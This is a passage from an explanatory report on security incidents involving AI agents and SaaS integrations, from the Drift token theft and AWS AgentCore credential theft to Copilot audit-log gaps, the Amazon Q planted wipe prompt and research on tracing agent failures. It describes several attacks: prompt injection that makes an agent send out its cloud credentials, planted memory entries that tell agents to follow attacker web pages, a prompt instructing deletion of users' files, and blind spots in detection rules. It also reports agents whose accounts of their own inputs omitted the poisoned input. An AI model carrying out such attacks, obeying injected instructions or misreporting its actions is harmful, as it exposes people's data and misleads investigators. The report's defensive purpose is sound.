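That difference protected Okta, an identity security company that also used Drift. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), someone tried to use a stolen Drift token to get into its Salesforce account and failed, because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved addresses. Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that the company had found a "short burst of attempts" in its records. Few companies set such limits, because the work is manual, every vendor has to supply its addresses, and many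 online services don't offer the option. Okta sells products in this area, but the setting that protected it was an ordinary Salesforce feature. Okta also recommends tokens that work only for the program that received them.

### How Cloudflare reconstructed the theft

Cloudflare (2025), which runs network and security services for websites, published the most detailed account by a victim. It used Drift to let website visitors contact it, and Salesforce to manage support cases. Its investigators timed the intruder's actions to the second. All times here are in UTC.

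The intruder first logged in at 22:14 on 12 August, using the integration's stolen credential, and listed the types of record in the account. The next evening it examined how Cloudflare's support cases were structured and ran a broad query that returned a first batch of case data. On 14 August it spent hours counting customers and users, looking at how staff handled cases, and checking how many automated requests Salesforce would allow. After almost two days of inactivity, it returned on 16 August, counted the cases, and left again.

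The main theft took about four minutes on 17 August:

- 11:11:23: the intruder logs in from a new address.
- 11:11:56: it starts a bulk export of the support cases.
- 11:15:18: the export ends.
- 11:15:42: the intruder deletes the export job.

The deletion removed what Cloudflare calls the primary evidence, but the company could still reconstruct the attack from "residual logs". Cloudflare does not specify which log supplied each entry, but says it confirmed the extent of the theft by reviewing its integrations, login activity, network logs and data from its own devices. Larsen and colleagues found that the intruder had also deleted its query jobs at other victims, and that this had not affected the logs. They list the records a Salesforce customer can consult, including event logs for the Drift account, the app's login activity and a log of the queries that ran. A customer can also ask Salesforce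 for the intruder's queries. The stolen token evidently let the intruder delete its own job but not Salesforce's record of it, and this separation makes an audit trail useful after a break-in.

Cloudflare's timeline starts on 9 August, three days before the intruder entered its Salesforce account. That day, someone tested whether a Cloudflare customer's API token still worked, using the same IP address as the intruder's first login. The token did not work. Cloudflare doesn't know where it came from, but suggests the intruder may have found it in the records of another Drift customer. If so, the intruder was already testing credentials from one victim while still attacking others.

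Cloudflare used the logs to explain the theft afterwards, but had not detected it from them. It began responding on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it, six days after the export and three days after the tokens had stopped working. Salesloft had posted a notice on 20 August, but Cloudflare had no indication then that its own account was affected. The company now recommends monitoring for large exports and logins from unfamiliar places, but concedes that traffic between two outside services, such as Drift and Salesforce, can be difficult to log.

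The intruder got the subject lines and text of support cases, along with customers' contact details, but no attachments. Cloudflare does not ask customers to put credentials in support cases, but they sometimes paste in keys or logs when troubleshooting. The company searched the stolen text for strings that looked like Cloudflare credentials and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with them.

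The stolen text may have contained more than the 104 secrets found, because the search covered only credentials that Cloudflare had issued. Customers might also have pasted in database passwords or keys for other companies' services, which Cloudflare could not replace. On 2 September, Cloudflare notified the affected customers and urged customers to replace any credential they had ever shared in a support case.

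### One vendor, hundreds of customers

Tyler McLellan, another Google analyst, told CyberScoop that the intruder could use a single token stolen from Salesloft to get the tokens of "any Drift linked organization". After breaking into that one vendor, the intruder needed no help from anyone at the companies whose records it took. UNC6040, the other group in the FBI's alert, had to work much harder for the same kind of data. Its members phoned companies one at a time, posed as IT support, and talked employees into giving up their passwords or approving a malicious app.

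Any vendor whose agent connects to its customers' internal data has a similar store of tokens to protect. The agent may need any customer's token at any moment, so the vendor must keep the tokens where its software can reach them. A customer with excellent security can still lose its data through a weakness at the vendor that it cannot see. Each new customer also makes the store more valuable to a thief, while the security around it may stay the same.

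Attackers have repeated the method. According to Okta, they stole tokens in autumn 2025 from Gainsight, a maker of customer management software, and the tokens gave access to more than 200 organisations. The closest parallel is the attack on Klue, whose AI platform collects information about its customers' competitors. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) describes how an intruder used a stolen GitHub token on 11 June 2026 to add code to the service that connects Klue to other products. The code collected customers' OAuth tokens. Salesforce alerted Klue the next day, and Klue disabled the stolen GitHub token and replaced the OAuth credentials that morning. The investigators could not establish how the intruder had got the GitHub token.

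The intrusion was short, but more than a dozen organisations confirmed they were affected, including the password manager LastPass and several security companies, according to the *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. The attackers, who call themselves Icarus, then sent extortion emails. Klue could connect to at least nine services, including Slack, Google Drive and Zoom.

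The Klue case also shows a limit of the address restrictions that protected Okta. They stop a thief who uses a stolen token from an unapproved address, but may not stop an intruder who can run code inside the vendor's own service, because queries sent from there come from an approved address. Encrypting the stored tokens has the same weakness, since the service has to decrypt a token to use it. Limiting what each token can do still helps in both cases.

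### Vercel and the employee who clicked "Allow All"

The breach at Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, began with a connection made by one employee, whereas companies themselves had chosen to connect Drift and Klue. Vercel (2026) traces the April 2026 incident to a compromise of Context.ai, a small AI company whose tool the employee used. Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the tool let AI agents act in a user's other applications. An intruder got into Context.ai's cloud environment in March and probably took users' OAuth tokens. The employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The intruder used that access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, moved from there into Vercel's internal systems, and decrypted settings that some of Vercel's customers had stored. Vercel calls these settings "non-sensitive", meaning only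 that nobody had marked them as sensitive, and it told customers to replace any API keys, tokens and database passwords among them.

Neither company mentions prompt injection in its statement. Vercel stresses the compromise of the outside tool and the attacker's sophistication, while Context AI points out that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access to the company's Google Workspace. Both are probably right about the cause. Vercel was not a customer of Context AI, so a review of its approved suppliers could easily have missed the connection. Context AI had detected and stopped the March intrusion and informed one customer, but it learned only in April, partly from information that Vercel provided, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens.

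## AgentCorruption: from one public agent to every agent in a cloud account

AgentCorruption, an attack that the security company Zenity disclosed on 8 October 2026, began by deceiving a model. A message in a chat window made a public agent hand over its cloud credentials, which then gave access to the customer's other agents. As far as published accounts show, the intruders at Drift, Klue and Vercel did not have to deceive a model.

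Zenity found the problem in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which AWS customers deploy and run agents. Zenity Labs' *Security Research* published the work in three posts by Lana Salameh, Dmitry Lozovoy and Tamir Ishay Sharbat, alongside a talk at the SecTor conference in Toronto, according to Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026). The attack reached the agents in the same account and the same region, a geographical area of AWS's cloud, according to Cornelißen's *AgentCorruption* (2026). Spcnet.it's headline refers to all the AgentCore agents in a region, which could be read to include other customers' agents.

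### One message, one set of keys

AgentCore runs each agent in its own *microVM*, a small virtual machine that separates it from other agents. The agent still needs other AWS services, for example to call a language model or save a conversation, so it has an execution role. A *metadata service* inside the microVM supplies temporary credentials for that role to any program that requests them. AWS's ordinary virtual servers have supplied credentials this way for years.

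The arrangement is reasonable if the programs on a machine do only what their owner wrote them to do, but an agent that takes requests from strangers can be told to do other things. Zenity's researchers built a simple agent with Strands, a software kit for writing agents, and gave it the kit's ready-made tool for web requests. They asked it in the chat to read the metadata service and send the result to their own server, and it did. The attack also worked with a tool for running shell commands. The credentials were valid outside AgentCore, so the researchers could continue the attack from their own computer without the agent.

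Zenity concluded that the isolation failure was "at the platform level, not the tool level", because anything that can send traffic out can also reach the metadata service. Removing one tool therefore helps little if another can still make web requests. But an agent whose only tool looks up orders in a single database would probably have had no way to carry out the message's instructions. Zenity tested an agent it had built itself, so we don't know how many companies' public agents would have followed the same message.

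### What the default role allowed

Anyone who steals these credentials can do whatever the role permits. According to Zenity, AgentCore's default execution role covered all AgentCore resources in the region, though it could have been limited to one agent. The table compares the two scopes. A container image holds an agent's code and everything the code needs to run.

| Permission | What an agent uses it for | What the default role exposed | What a role limited to one agent would expose |
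|---|---|---|---|
| List log groups | finding its own logs | a list of every agent in the region, with the identifiers of their memories | its own logs' names |
| Download container images | starting from its own packaged code | every agent's source code, and whatever else was in the package | its own code |
| Invoke agents | handing a task to another agent | internal agents that were never meant to be public | only the agents it works with, if any |
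| List users, sessions and messages | continuing an earlier conversation | private conversations of all users | conversations of its own users |
| Create and delete memory entries | saving a conversation and tidying it up | other agents' conversation histories and long-term memory | its own history and memory |
| Retrieve stored keys | logging in to connected services | API keys and OAuth secrets for connected services | keys for its own services |

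Each of these permissions has an ordinary purpose, and the problem was their scope. The researchers could also combine them. The seemingly harmless permission to list log groups gave them the memory identifiers they needed to read and change what other agents had stored.

Suppose a shop runs a public agent for delivery questions and an internal one that answers staff questions about pay. Under the default role, a stranger who chatted with the delivery agent could have gone on to read employees' questions about their pay, or to question the internal agent directly. If each agent had its own narrow role, the stranger would have had access only to the delivery agent.

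Cornelißen also says that a narrow role would have confined the damage to one agent. That damage could still be large, because the delivery agent has to remember its conversations with all its customers. A thief using its role could read those conversations, along with any keys the agent uses to look up orders.

The microVMs kept the agents' running programs apart, but the role still let the attacker get from the public agent to the others. In OMNI-LEAK, an injection had to pass from agent to agent in their messages. Here the attacker could reach agents that had never exchanged a message with the public one, so a diagram of which agents talk to each other would not have shown the path.

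### A false memory outlasts the keys

The stolen credentials expire within hours, so Zenity's researchers used the permission to write memory entries to keep their influence for longer. They planted entries in other agents' long-term memory instructing each agent to fetch an attacker-controlled web page before every answer and follow the instructions there.

After that, an attacker needs no credentials. The agent retrieves the false entry along with its real memories, fetches the page and receives whatever instructions the attacker currently has there. The employee using the agent sees the company's usual agent and has no obvious reason to be suspicious.

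Unit 42 had already shown a slower way to poison the memory of an agent on Amazon Bedrock. The attacker had to trick a user into giving the agent a malicious web page or document. Text in it made the agent include the attacker's instructions in the summary it wrote at the end of the session. The agent's software added those instructions to its prompts in later sessions, and the agent silently sent out the user's conversation history. Unit 42 stressed that this was a case of the wider prompt injection problem, not a flaw in Bedrock.

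In Unit 42's version, a model had to be fooled before anything false entered the memory, so a filter on incoming text might catch the attack. Zenity's researchers used valid credentials to write to the memory directly, so there was no web page or document to filter. The model still has to follow the false entry when it later reads it, and a more resistant model might refuse.

Revoking the credentials or narrowing the role does not remove the false entries. Somebody has to find them in the memory, which may be difficult because real memories are also plain sentences about how to treat a user. The default role could also delete conversation records, so the stored history is poor evidence of what happened. By contrast, Salesforce's logs were intact after the Drift theft.

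### Unit 42's "God Mode"

Unit 42 had reported a very similar role to AWS on 17 November 2025, about five weeks before Zenity's first report. It examined the AgentCore starter toolkit, an AWS program that sets up a place for a new agent to run, a memory store, a repository for the agent's image and an execution role. The execution roles the toolkit created applied to resources across the whole account. Unit 42 called the result Agent God Mode.

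Unit 42 assumed that an attacker had already taken over one agent and examined what the role would then allow, while Zenity also showed how a stranger could get the credentials by chatting with an agent. Unit 42 found memory identifiers differently from Zenity, by using the role to download another agent's container image and reading the identifier in a configuration file inside it.

Unit 42's role could also download any container image in the account, including those of unrelated software, and use any *code interpreter*, a sandbox in which agents run code. Code interpreters have their own execution roles, so an agent with few permissions could run code under a role with many more. This requires permission to use somebody else's interpreter but no deception.

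Unit 42 demonstrated how to steal images and access memory. Mitigant, which sells cloud attack simulations, reports in *AgentCore or AgentSore* that it later confirmed all four routes: images, memory, code interpreters and calls to other agents.

In response to Unit 42, AWS added a warning to its documentation that describes the default roles as "designed for development and testing purposes" and advises against deploying them in production. AWS's security team was firmer in a statement to Unit 42, saying that these roles do not follow the principle of least privilege and "should never be used in a production system".

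### Expected behaviour or a flaw?

Cornelißen gives the dates of Zenity's dealings with AWS, all according to Zenity:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports that an agent can be made to read the metadata service |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports the breadth of the default role |
| 14 February | AgentCore switches to a newer version of the metadata service, and all newly deployed agents start with it |
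| 25 February | AWS tells Zenity it is working on the cause; the role stays the same |
| 12 April | AWS closes the first report as "informative" |
| 22 June | Zenity tests again and finds the role's permissions unchanged |
| 29 September | Zenity finds the role much more restricted |
| 8 October | Zenity publishes |

The newer metadata service gives credentials only to a program that first gets a session token from it. A tool that can only fetch pages can't get the credentials, but one that can run commands can still request the token. Cornelißen therefore describes the first step as harder since February, but not impossible.

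The later change, to the default role's permissions, mattered more. By 29 September the role could no longer invoke other agents, read private conversations or retrieve keys from Secrets Manager, AWS's store for passwords and keys. AWS had also narrowed other permissions. Zenity doesn't know when between June and September AWS made the change.

AWS does not regard any of this as a vulnerability. According to Cornelißen, a spokesperson told CSO Online and The Next Web that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". AWS has a good case on the metadata service. Programs on a virtual machine need credentials from somewhere, and supplying temporary ones is safer than having developers write permanent keys into the code. The operator of a public agent also chooses whether to give it a tool that can fetch any address. AWS advises customers to start an agent's role with no permissions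 and add only what each task requires.

The default role is much harder to defend, partly because of that guidance. AWS advised customers to start with no permissions but supplied a role that granted nearly everything. A default mostly affects people who don't read the documentation before they deploy, so the guidance was little help to them. AgentCore is also a service for running agents in production, so a default role that AWS considers unfit for production was bound to be used there. ServiceNow's answer to AppOmni had the same weakness.

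Zenity has a commercial interest in the dispute. It announced a security product for AgentCore on 2 December 2025, three weeks before it sent AWS its first report, and called itself the first to cover the platform from development to operation (Zenity, 2025). Unit 42's parent company and Mitigant also sell cloud security. The best evidence that the role was too broad therefore comes from AWS, which had no such interest but removed the permissions Zenity had complained about. If ordinary agents can run without those permissions now, they probably could have in January.

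Customers who deployed agents earlier should still check their roles, because a new default may not change existing roles. Mitigant notes that AWS users are now advised to replace the starter toolkit with a newer command-line program.

### Reaching the same keys without the model

*AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*, from the access management vendor BeyondTrust, describes a way to get the same credentials without conversing with the agent. The attacker already has some access to the customer's AWS account, perhaps through an employee's stolen login. One AgentCore permission lets its holder run commands inside an agent's microVM with full control of the machine. These commands never reach the model, so its guardrails never run. The attacker can then read the role's credentials and gain every permission the role has.

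AWS recommends giving this permission only to people who need to run commands directly. But AWS's ready-made policy for full access to AgentCore includes it, as does any customer policy that allows all AgentCore actions, so an organisation may have granted it to many people without noticing. Agents that accept only signed web tokens as proof of identity, instead of AWS permissions, reject the commands.

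BeyondTrust found the same credential design in four parts of AgentCore: the runtime that hosts customers' own agents, a version called Harness in which AWS manages the agent's loop, the code interpreter, and a browser that agents can control. An attacker who is allowed to create one of these and attach a role to it can do even better by choosing the most powerful role AgentCore can use. Code interpreters and browsers can also run without a role, which leaves no role credentials to steal. BeyondTrust recommends this whenever their work does not need other AWS services.

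The log entry BeyondTrust published from its own test is dated 26 May 2026, three months after AgentCore moved to the newer metadata service. That service requires a session token, but commands already running inside the microVM could evidently get one.

Ordinary software flaws can also expose agents' credentials. In September, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported two flaws in AgentCore's development kit that could let attackers run commands in agents' sandboxes and reach AWS credentials. A day earlier, *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) described research by BeyondTrust's Phantom Labs in which a software package's name was enough to reach an agent's credentials.

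A narrow role reduces the loss whichever route the attacker takes, whereas a model that refused every injection would block only Zenity's route. It is hard to know in advance which permissions an agent will need, but AWS offers two tools that help. One drafts a role from the record of what an agent has used. The other, a *permission boundary*, sets a maximum that holds even if somebody later widens the role. AWS has also previewed separate identities for individual agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*.

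### What the cloud logs record

CloudTrail is AWS's record of requests to its services, and the first place an investigator would look after an attack like this. According to Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role* and BeyondTrust, by default it logs the creation of AgentCore resources but not their use. Starting a session or invoking an agent leaves no entry unless the customer has turned on data events, an extra category of logging.

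| Activity | In CloudTrail by default? | Is the content recorded anywhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a runtime, harness, code interpreter or browser | yes | yes, including the role attached to it |
| Running commands directly in a runtime or harness | no | yes, in a separate log that AWS creates automatically |
| Running code in a code interpreter | no | only if the customer sets up delivery of its logs |
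| Controlling a browser | no | no, AWS records only details of the session |

Turning on data events fills part of the gap. Each entry then shows who made the request, when, from which network address and to which resource. It does not show the command or code they sent, which an investigator can find only in the separate logs. Even with all logging turned on, a customer cannot see what an attacker did during a browser session.

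In Zenity's attack, the thief invoked internal agents using the public agent's role. By default, CloudTrail would not have logged those calls. With data events turned on, it would have logged them under the public agent's role. Elastic calls this an attribution gap, because CloudTrail records the owner of the credentials even when someone else has stolen and used them.

The gap widens if agents share an identity, because a log entry then does not even show which agent lost its credentials. AWS advises against using a single account for several agents and against letting agents use a human employee's credentials, which makes it impossible to tell the agent's actions from the employee's.

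### Detecting a role outside its runtime

If the identity in the log looks right, defenders have to look for unusual behaviour. Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* searches CloudTrail every five minutes and raises an alert when an agent's role successfully calls an AWS service it has never called before. An AgentCore agent normally uses only the few services that run models and agents or handle logs and metrics. If a role that has only ever run a support agent starts listing the company's servers or user accounts, somebody has probably stolen its credentials.

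Despite its name, the rule does not check where a request came from. It excludes the services that agents normally use, and most of Zenity's attack relied on those services. Listing the logs, downloading images, invoking other agents and changing their memories would not have triggered an alert. Retrieving a key from Secrets Manager would have, provided the agent had never used that store itself, but AWS has since removed that permission from the default role. The rule is better suited to detecting an attacker who tries to move from the agents into the rest of the account, which is the case Elastic describes.

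The rule also identifies roles by name, so an organisation that names its roles differently has to adapt it. It will produce false alarms whenever developers connect an agent to a new service. Elastic advises confirming that someone approved the connection and then excluding it from the rule.

Network addresses would be a more direct signal. A request made with an agent's credentials from a rented server outside AWS is suspicious even if it only reads the agent's own memory. Elastic recommends comparing addresses after an alert has gone off. Much of Zenity's attack stayed within services the rule ignores, so it would be worth comparing addresses for those services too. For most AgentCore activity, that requires paying for data events first.

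When a theft is confirmed, Elastic advises revoking the role's active sessions, replacing any secrets it could reach, restricting the role, and reviewing everything it did since the first unusual call. After an attack like Zenity's, the review should start earlier than that call, because the thief may have spent hours in the ignored services before raising an alert. The review also has to include the long-term memory of every agent the role could write to.

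## Copilot's missing audit entries and the difficulty of reconstructing events

AgentCore customers could pay for fuller logs. Microsoft 365 Copilot customers had less reason to suspect a gap, because organisations that audit Microsoft 365 get Copilot's entries automatically, according to Microsoft's documentation. But for part of 2025, Copilot could summarise a file without the log showing that it had read the file.

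Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, came across the problem on 4 July 2025. He was trying to generate log entries to test a feature his company was developing, and noticed that some were missing.

### What the log left out

When an employee asks Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log should gain a CopilotInteraction entry showing that Copilot accessed the file on the employee's behalf. Korman found that the log did not record the access if Copilot gave the summary without a link to the file, as he explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. An employee could cause this for any file, including one they had never used with Copilot before, by asking Copilot to leave out the link. It could also happen by chance.

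Korman calls the log "empty" in these cases. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a narrower gap, in which the log entry lacked details of files stored in SharePoint. On that account, an investigator could still see when the employee had used Copilot, but not which SharePoint files it had read.

Korman reported the flaw at once, and Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July. Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August and applied it to Copilot directly, so customers had nothing to install. Audit entries now include the file details. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, had disclosed the same flaw a year earlier, but Microsoft did not fix it then.

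Microsoft decided not to tell customers about the flaw or assign it a CVE number. It first told Korman that it issues CVE numbers only when customers have to act. When he pointed out that its published policy was different, it replied that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". Korman accepts that this reason fits the policy but thinks the policy is wrong. He published his account after Microsoft confirmed on 14 August that it had no plans to disclose the flaw.

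Microsoft's first reason makes sense for most software flaws, where customers are safe once the supplier has repaired the software. It doesn't apply to audit logs, because people use old entries for years. Even after the repair, customers needed to stop treating their logs from before 18 August as complete.

### Proving who read a file

Suppose a salesperson leaves for a competitor in September 2025, and her old employer wants to know whether she read the price list in July. An entry naming the price list would be good evidence that Copilot read it for her account. The lack of an entry would prove little, because Copilot could have summarised the file without logging it. An innocent salesperson therefore couldn't use the log to clear herself. Korman raises the same problem for lawsuits and for organisations that rely on the log to meet US health privacy rules.

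The text of the conversation would help reconstruct events, but the general audit log omits it. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* gives two good reasons for this. Including the text would let administrators read everyone's conversations, and would let an attacker who took over an administrator's account do the same. The chat history may not contain the missing text either. Korman wanted to publish a screenshot of a case that had happened by chance, but Copilot had shortened the chat and he could no longer see it.

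Microsoft charges for audit logs of other companies' AI applications. It keeps these logs for 180 days, so an employer that discovers a theft seven months after it happened may find no record of it.

Korman noticed the gap because he knew which entries to expect. An organisation can check for similar gaps by having its assistant read test files in several ways and inspecting the log after each attempt.

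### What public records fixed in the Amazon Q case

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant that developers can add to their code editor as an extension. In July 2025 a hacker inserted a prompt into the extension's code instructing the agent to delete users' files and cloud resources, and Amazon released the altered version to the public. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported that the risk of actual deletion appeared low. According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), Amazon withdrew the version and said that no users were affected.

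Amazon develops its Q extension publicly on GitHub, so outsiders could investigate. The timeline below comes from Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, which draws on GitHub and GH Archive, a separate archive of public GitHub activity.

| July 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13th, 07:52 | An account posts an abusive complaint about Amazon Q |
| 13th, 19:26 | A different account adds an apparently harmless backup file |
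| 13th, 19:41 | An automation account creates a tag, a label for one version of the code |
| 13th, 20:10 | The account that complained puts the malicious prompt into the backup file |
| 13th, 20:30 | The same account changes the packaging script so that releases include the file |
| 17th, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 |
| 18th, 23:21 | A correction removes the change to the packaging script |
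| 19th, 03:58 | Amazon releases version 1.85.0 |

Someone had since deleted the complaint and the tag, but GH Archive had recorded both. GitHub also keeps each commit (a saved change) under its own identifier even after the tag pointing to it is deleted, so the malicious prompt was still readable. Comparing version 1.84.0 with the previous version confirmed that the change to the packaging script had been released publicly.

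These records did not show how the hacker got permission to change Amazon's code. The hacker told 404 Media that they had proposed a change in late June from "a random account with no existing access" and received administrator credentials in return. A search of GH Archive for June found no activity in the repository by the account that later planted the prompt, but the hacker may have used another account. It was also unclear who had triggered the automation account. The change to the packaging script had the same description as a commit by the owner of the backup file, so the hacker may have been using a bystander's work as cover.

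AWS later confirmed that the attacker had exploited a flaw in its build service to take a token from memory, according to a follow-up on mbgsec (2025), the blog where the timeline first appeared. Bargury told The Stack that he still had not seen the commit that extracted the token.

Evidence was also disappearing. The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be deleting the attacker's public activity. The attacker's account and a related repository, which the timeline's author had read the day before, also disappeared. GH Archive still showed three uploads to that repository, but not the code in them.

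These records also cannot be used to check Amazon's statement about its users, because they show what Amazon released, whereas any deletion would have happened on a developer's computer or cloud account.

### Working backwards from an agent's action

GitHub had kept the exact text of each change, with a time and an account name, but someone investigating a running agent often has much less. For example, an investigator may have to find out why a company's agents paid a false invoice.

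The payment system's log names the account that made the payment, which may belong to the employee who was using the agent or be shared by several agents. The agents' own records can also be misleading about who gave an instruction. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines the traces that the personal assistant OpenClaw leaves on a computer. When OpenClaw's main agent delegates a task to a subagent, the subagent's transcript can label the instructions as coming from the user.

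The investigator then has to combine the agents' separate records. Each OpenClaw subagent has its own transcript. A registry lists which subagents ran and for what task, but by default it keeps each entry for at most about an hour. The main agent's transcript may still record the delegation. An earlier study that Gruber and Hilgert cite found no lasting log of the messages between agents in AutoGen, a multi-agent framework.

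Even with the right transcript, the text that led to the payment may be missing. OpenClaw does not store the full prompt it assembles for each model call. The investigator can approximate the prompt from OpenClaw's memory and settings files, but these may have changed since, and OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that manipulated text may exist only briefly, and recommends collecting as much of the agent's context as possible.

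A log may also be too general to identify the source. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an investigation of GPT-Researcher, an agent that had written a report containing false information. The log helped the researchers trace the cause to a poisoned document in the knowledge base, but not to the code that had let the document in. After they used the log to rule out what they could, 1,518 candidates remained, which would have taken hours to check by hand. Their tool, which analyses the application's source code, found the responsible code in all eight incidents they tested. It covers only applications with a fixed workflow, not agents like OpenClaw that choose their next step as they go.

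Rerunning a task may not show what happened or why. When Gruber and Hilgert gave OpenClaw the same request for a reminder more than once, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a checklist. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a particular input had caused an agent in a simulated bank to take an unauthorised action. The action did not recur in two reruns without the input, but it did not recur in two reruns with it either, so the test did not show whether the input was the cause.

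The investigator could ask the agent why it paid, but its answer would be no more reliable than the coding assistant's confession about exposed passwords. Reasoning recorded at the time is better evidence, but still weak. Gruber and Hilgert note that the providers of leading models now return only summaries of this reasoning, and that it often omits what influenced the model's answer. Yun and colleagues asked their agents to list the inputs behind each action. In four runs where an injection succeeded, each list for the first unauthorised action left out the poisoned input.

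An AI investigator can introduce its own errors. In the same study, the agents referred to their inputs by short labels, and other models had to work out which records the agents had cited. In 28 cases, this required a table linking labels to records. The researchers withheld the table, so the correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. Claude Sonnet still named a record in 26 of these cases, and 22 of its answers happened to be right. A test that measured only accuracy would have counted those 22 guesses as correct, although nobody could defend them in court. With the table, the models gave more answers that the evidence supported.

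### How often models find the mistake

Most of the research measures a simpler task with no attacker. A model reads the log of a failed run and names the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive mistake. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 such failures. The best accuracy in the paper that introduced it was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

The logs were part of the difficulty because they recorded what the agents wrote but not what they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that at least 21% of the Who&When failures could not be reliably attributed from such logs. They collected 220 failures with complete logs and tested the effect of removing information. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on much longer runs, averaging 156 steps.

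| Test | Responsible agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, without inputs or system details | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete logs | 66% | 30% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.5% | 30.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Kimi K3 | 61.5% | 31.5% |

Chen and colleagues used the same method in both of their rows, so better logs alone nearly doubled its success at finding the step. Letting a model rerun the system from suspected steps raised this to 33%. In these tests, the models knew the correct answer to the failed task. Without the answer, which is probably closer to an investigator's position, the method scored 59% and 26% on complete logs. Zhang and colleagues gave their models only the task and the log.

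Accuracy also depends on how the model searches the log. GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact step in 17% of Zhang and colleagues' cases when it read the whole log at once, and in 30% when it used their method. That method picks out suspicious steps and then checks whether an earlier instruction already contained the mistake.

People also find this task hard, so a score of 30% is less poor than it looks. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators studied the same failure independently, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and experts had to settle the disagreements. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several steps could often plausibly be responsible for a failure, in which case there may be no single correct step to find.

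Some higher scores come from failures that researchers created by inserting a mistake at a known step. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 such failures. On one part of it, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the right step in 56% to 59% of runs. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found it in all 311 runs with a simple classifier that looked at the words of each step separately. The inserted mistakes may have been obvious, or the insertion may have left recognisable traces in the wording. On another benchmark, a similar classifier tied with GPT-4.1 overall, but it found only 20% of the mistakes that agents had made by themselves, while GPT-4.1 found 55%.

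Models do better on broader questions when they can check things themselves. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, GPT-5.2 Codex sorted failures on software tasks into categories, such as a mistake by the agent or a defect in the task, and could run code and tests while investigating them. Its agreement with human judges was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.93 between the humans.

### Tracing an attack, and an attacker who hides it

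Attacks may be easier to trace than ordinary mistakes, because they often make an agent do something its user never asked for. The tool in *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from an action that someone has already found suspicious, identifies the tool calls that go beyond the user's request, and follows them back to the outside text that prompted them. It found where the injection entered in 94% of cases, even though the researchers had mixed the attacks with 9,000 ordinary tool calls.

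That result depends on good records. AgentTracer needs the agent's recorded reasoning to connect its actions, but the summaries of that reasoning that providers return may be incomplete. It also examines only the part of the log between the user's most recent request and the suspicious action. If an attacker had poisoned the agent's memory a week earlier, as Zenity's researchers could in AgentCore, the tool might trace the action to the memory but would not identify who had changed it.

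AgentTracer also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the logs, as do Yun and colleagues. They planned to test an attack that would shift blame to a harmless input, but the attack text never reached the agent in 214 runs. Researchers have therefore done little to test how well investigators cope with falsified evidence.

*HunterAgent* (2026) illustrates the danger with a conventional break-in, in which the attacker had erased part of a computer's logs. Tools that follow recorded connections stopped at the gap. An unconstrained AI investigator invented a direct link across it. HunterAgent proposed a longer chain of events, found a surviving record that supported one part, and marked another as only a lead. Such an answer is useful to an investigator because it separates what the evidence supports from what still needs checking.

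Gruber and Hilgert suggest that if a tool call appears in OpenClaw's runtime log but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript. But OpenClaw deletes those logs after 24 hours, so an investigator who arrives a week later may have nothing to compare the transcript with. Both records are also stored on the computer where the agent runs, so an attacker who controls an agent with broad access to that computer may be able to change both. Cloudflare could reconstruct the Drift theft because other logs survived after the intruder deleted the export job.

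## CaMeL: keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Logs help only after an attack. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that aims to stop an injection from steering an agent even when it fools a model. Unlike in an ordinary agent, a model chooses the steps from the user's request alone, before the system opens any document.

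### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on a design that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees outside content, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, ordinary software stores the summary under a name such as $VAR2 and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model can then tell the software to show $VAR2 to the user without reading the summary itself.

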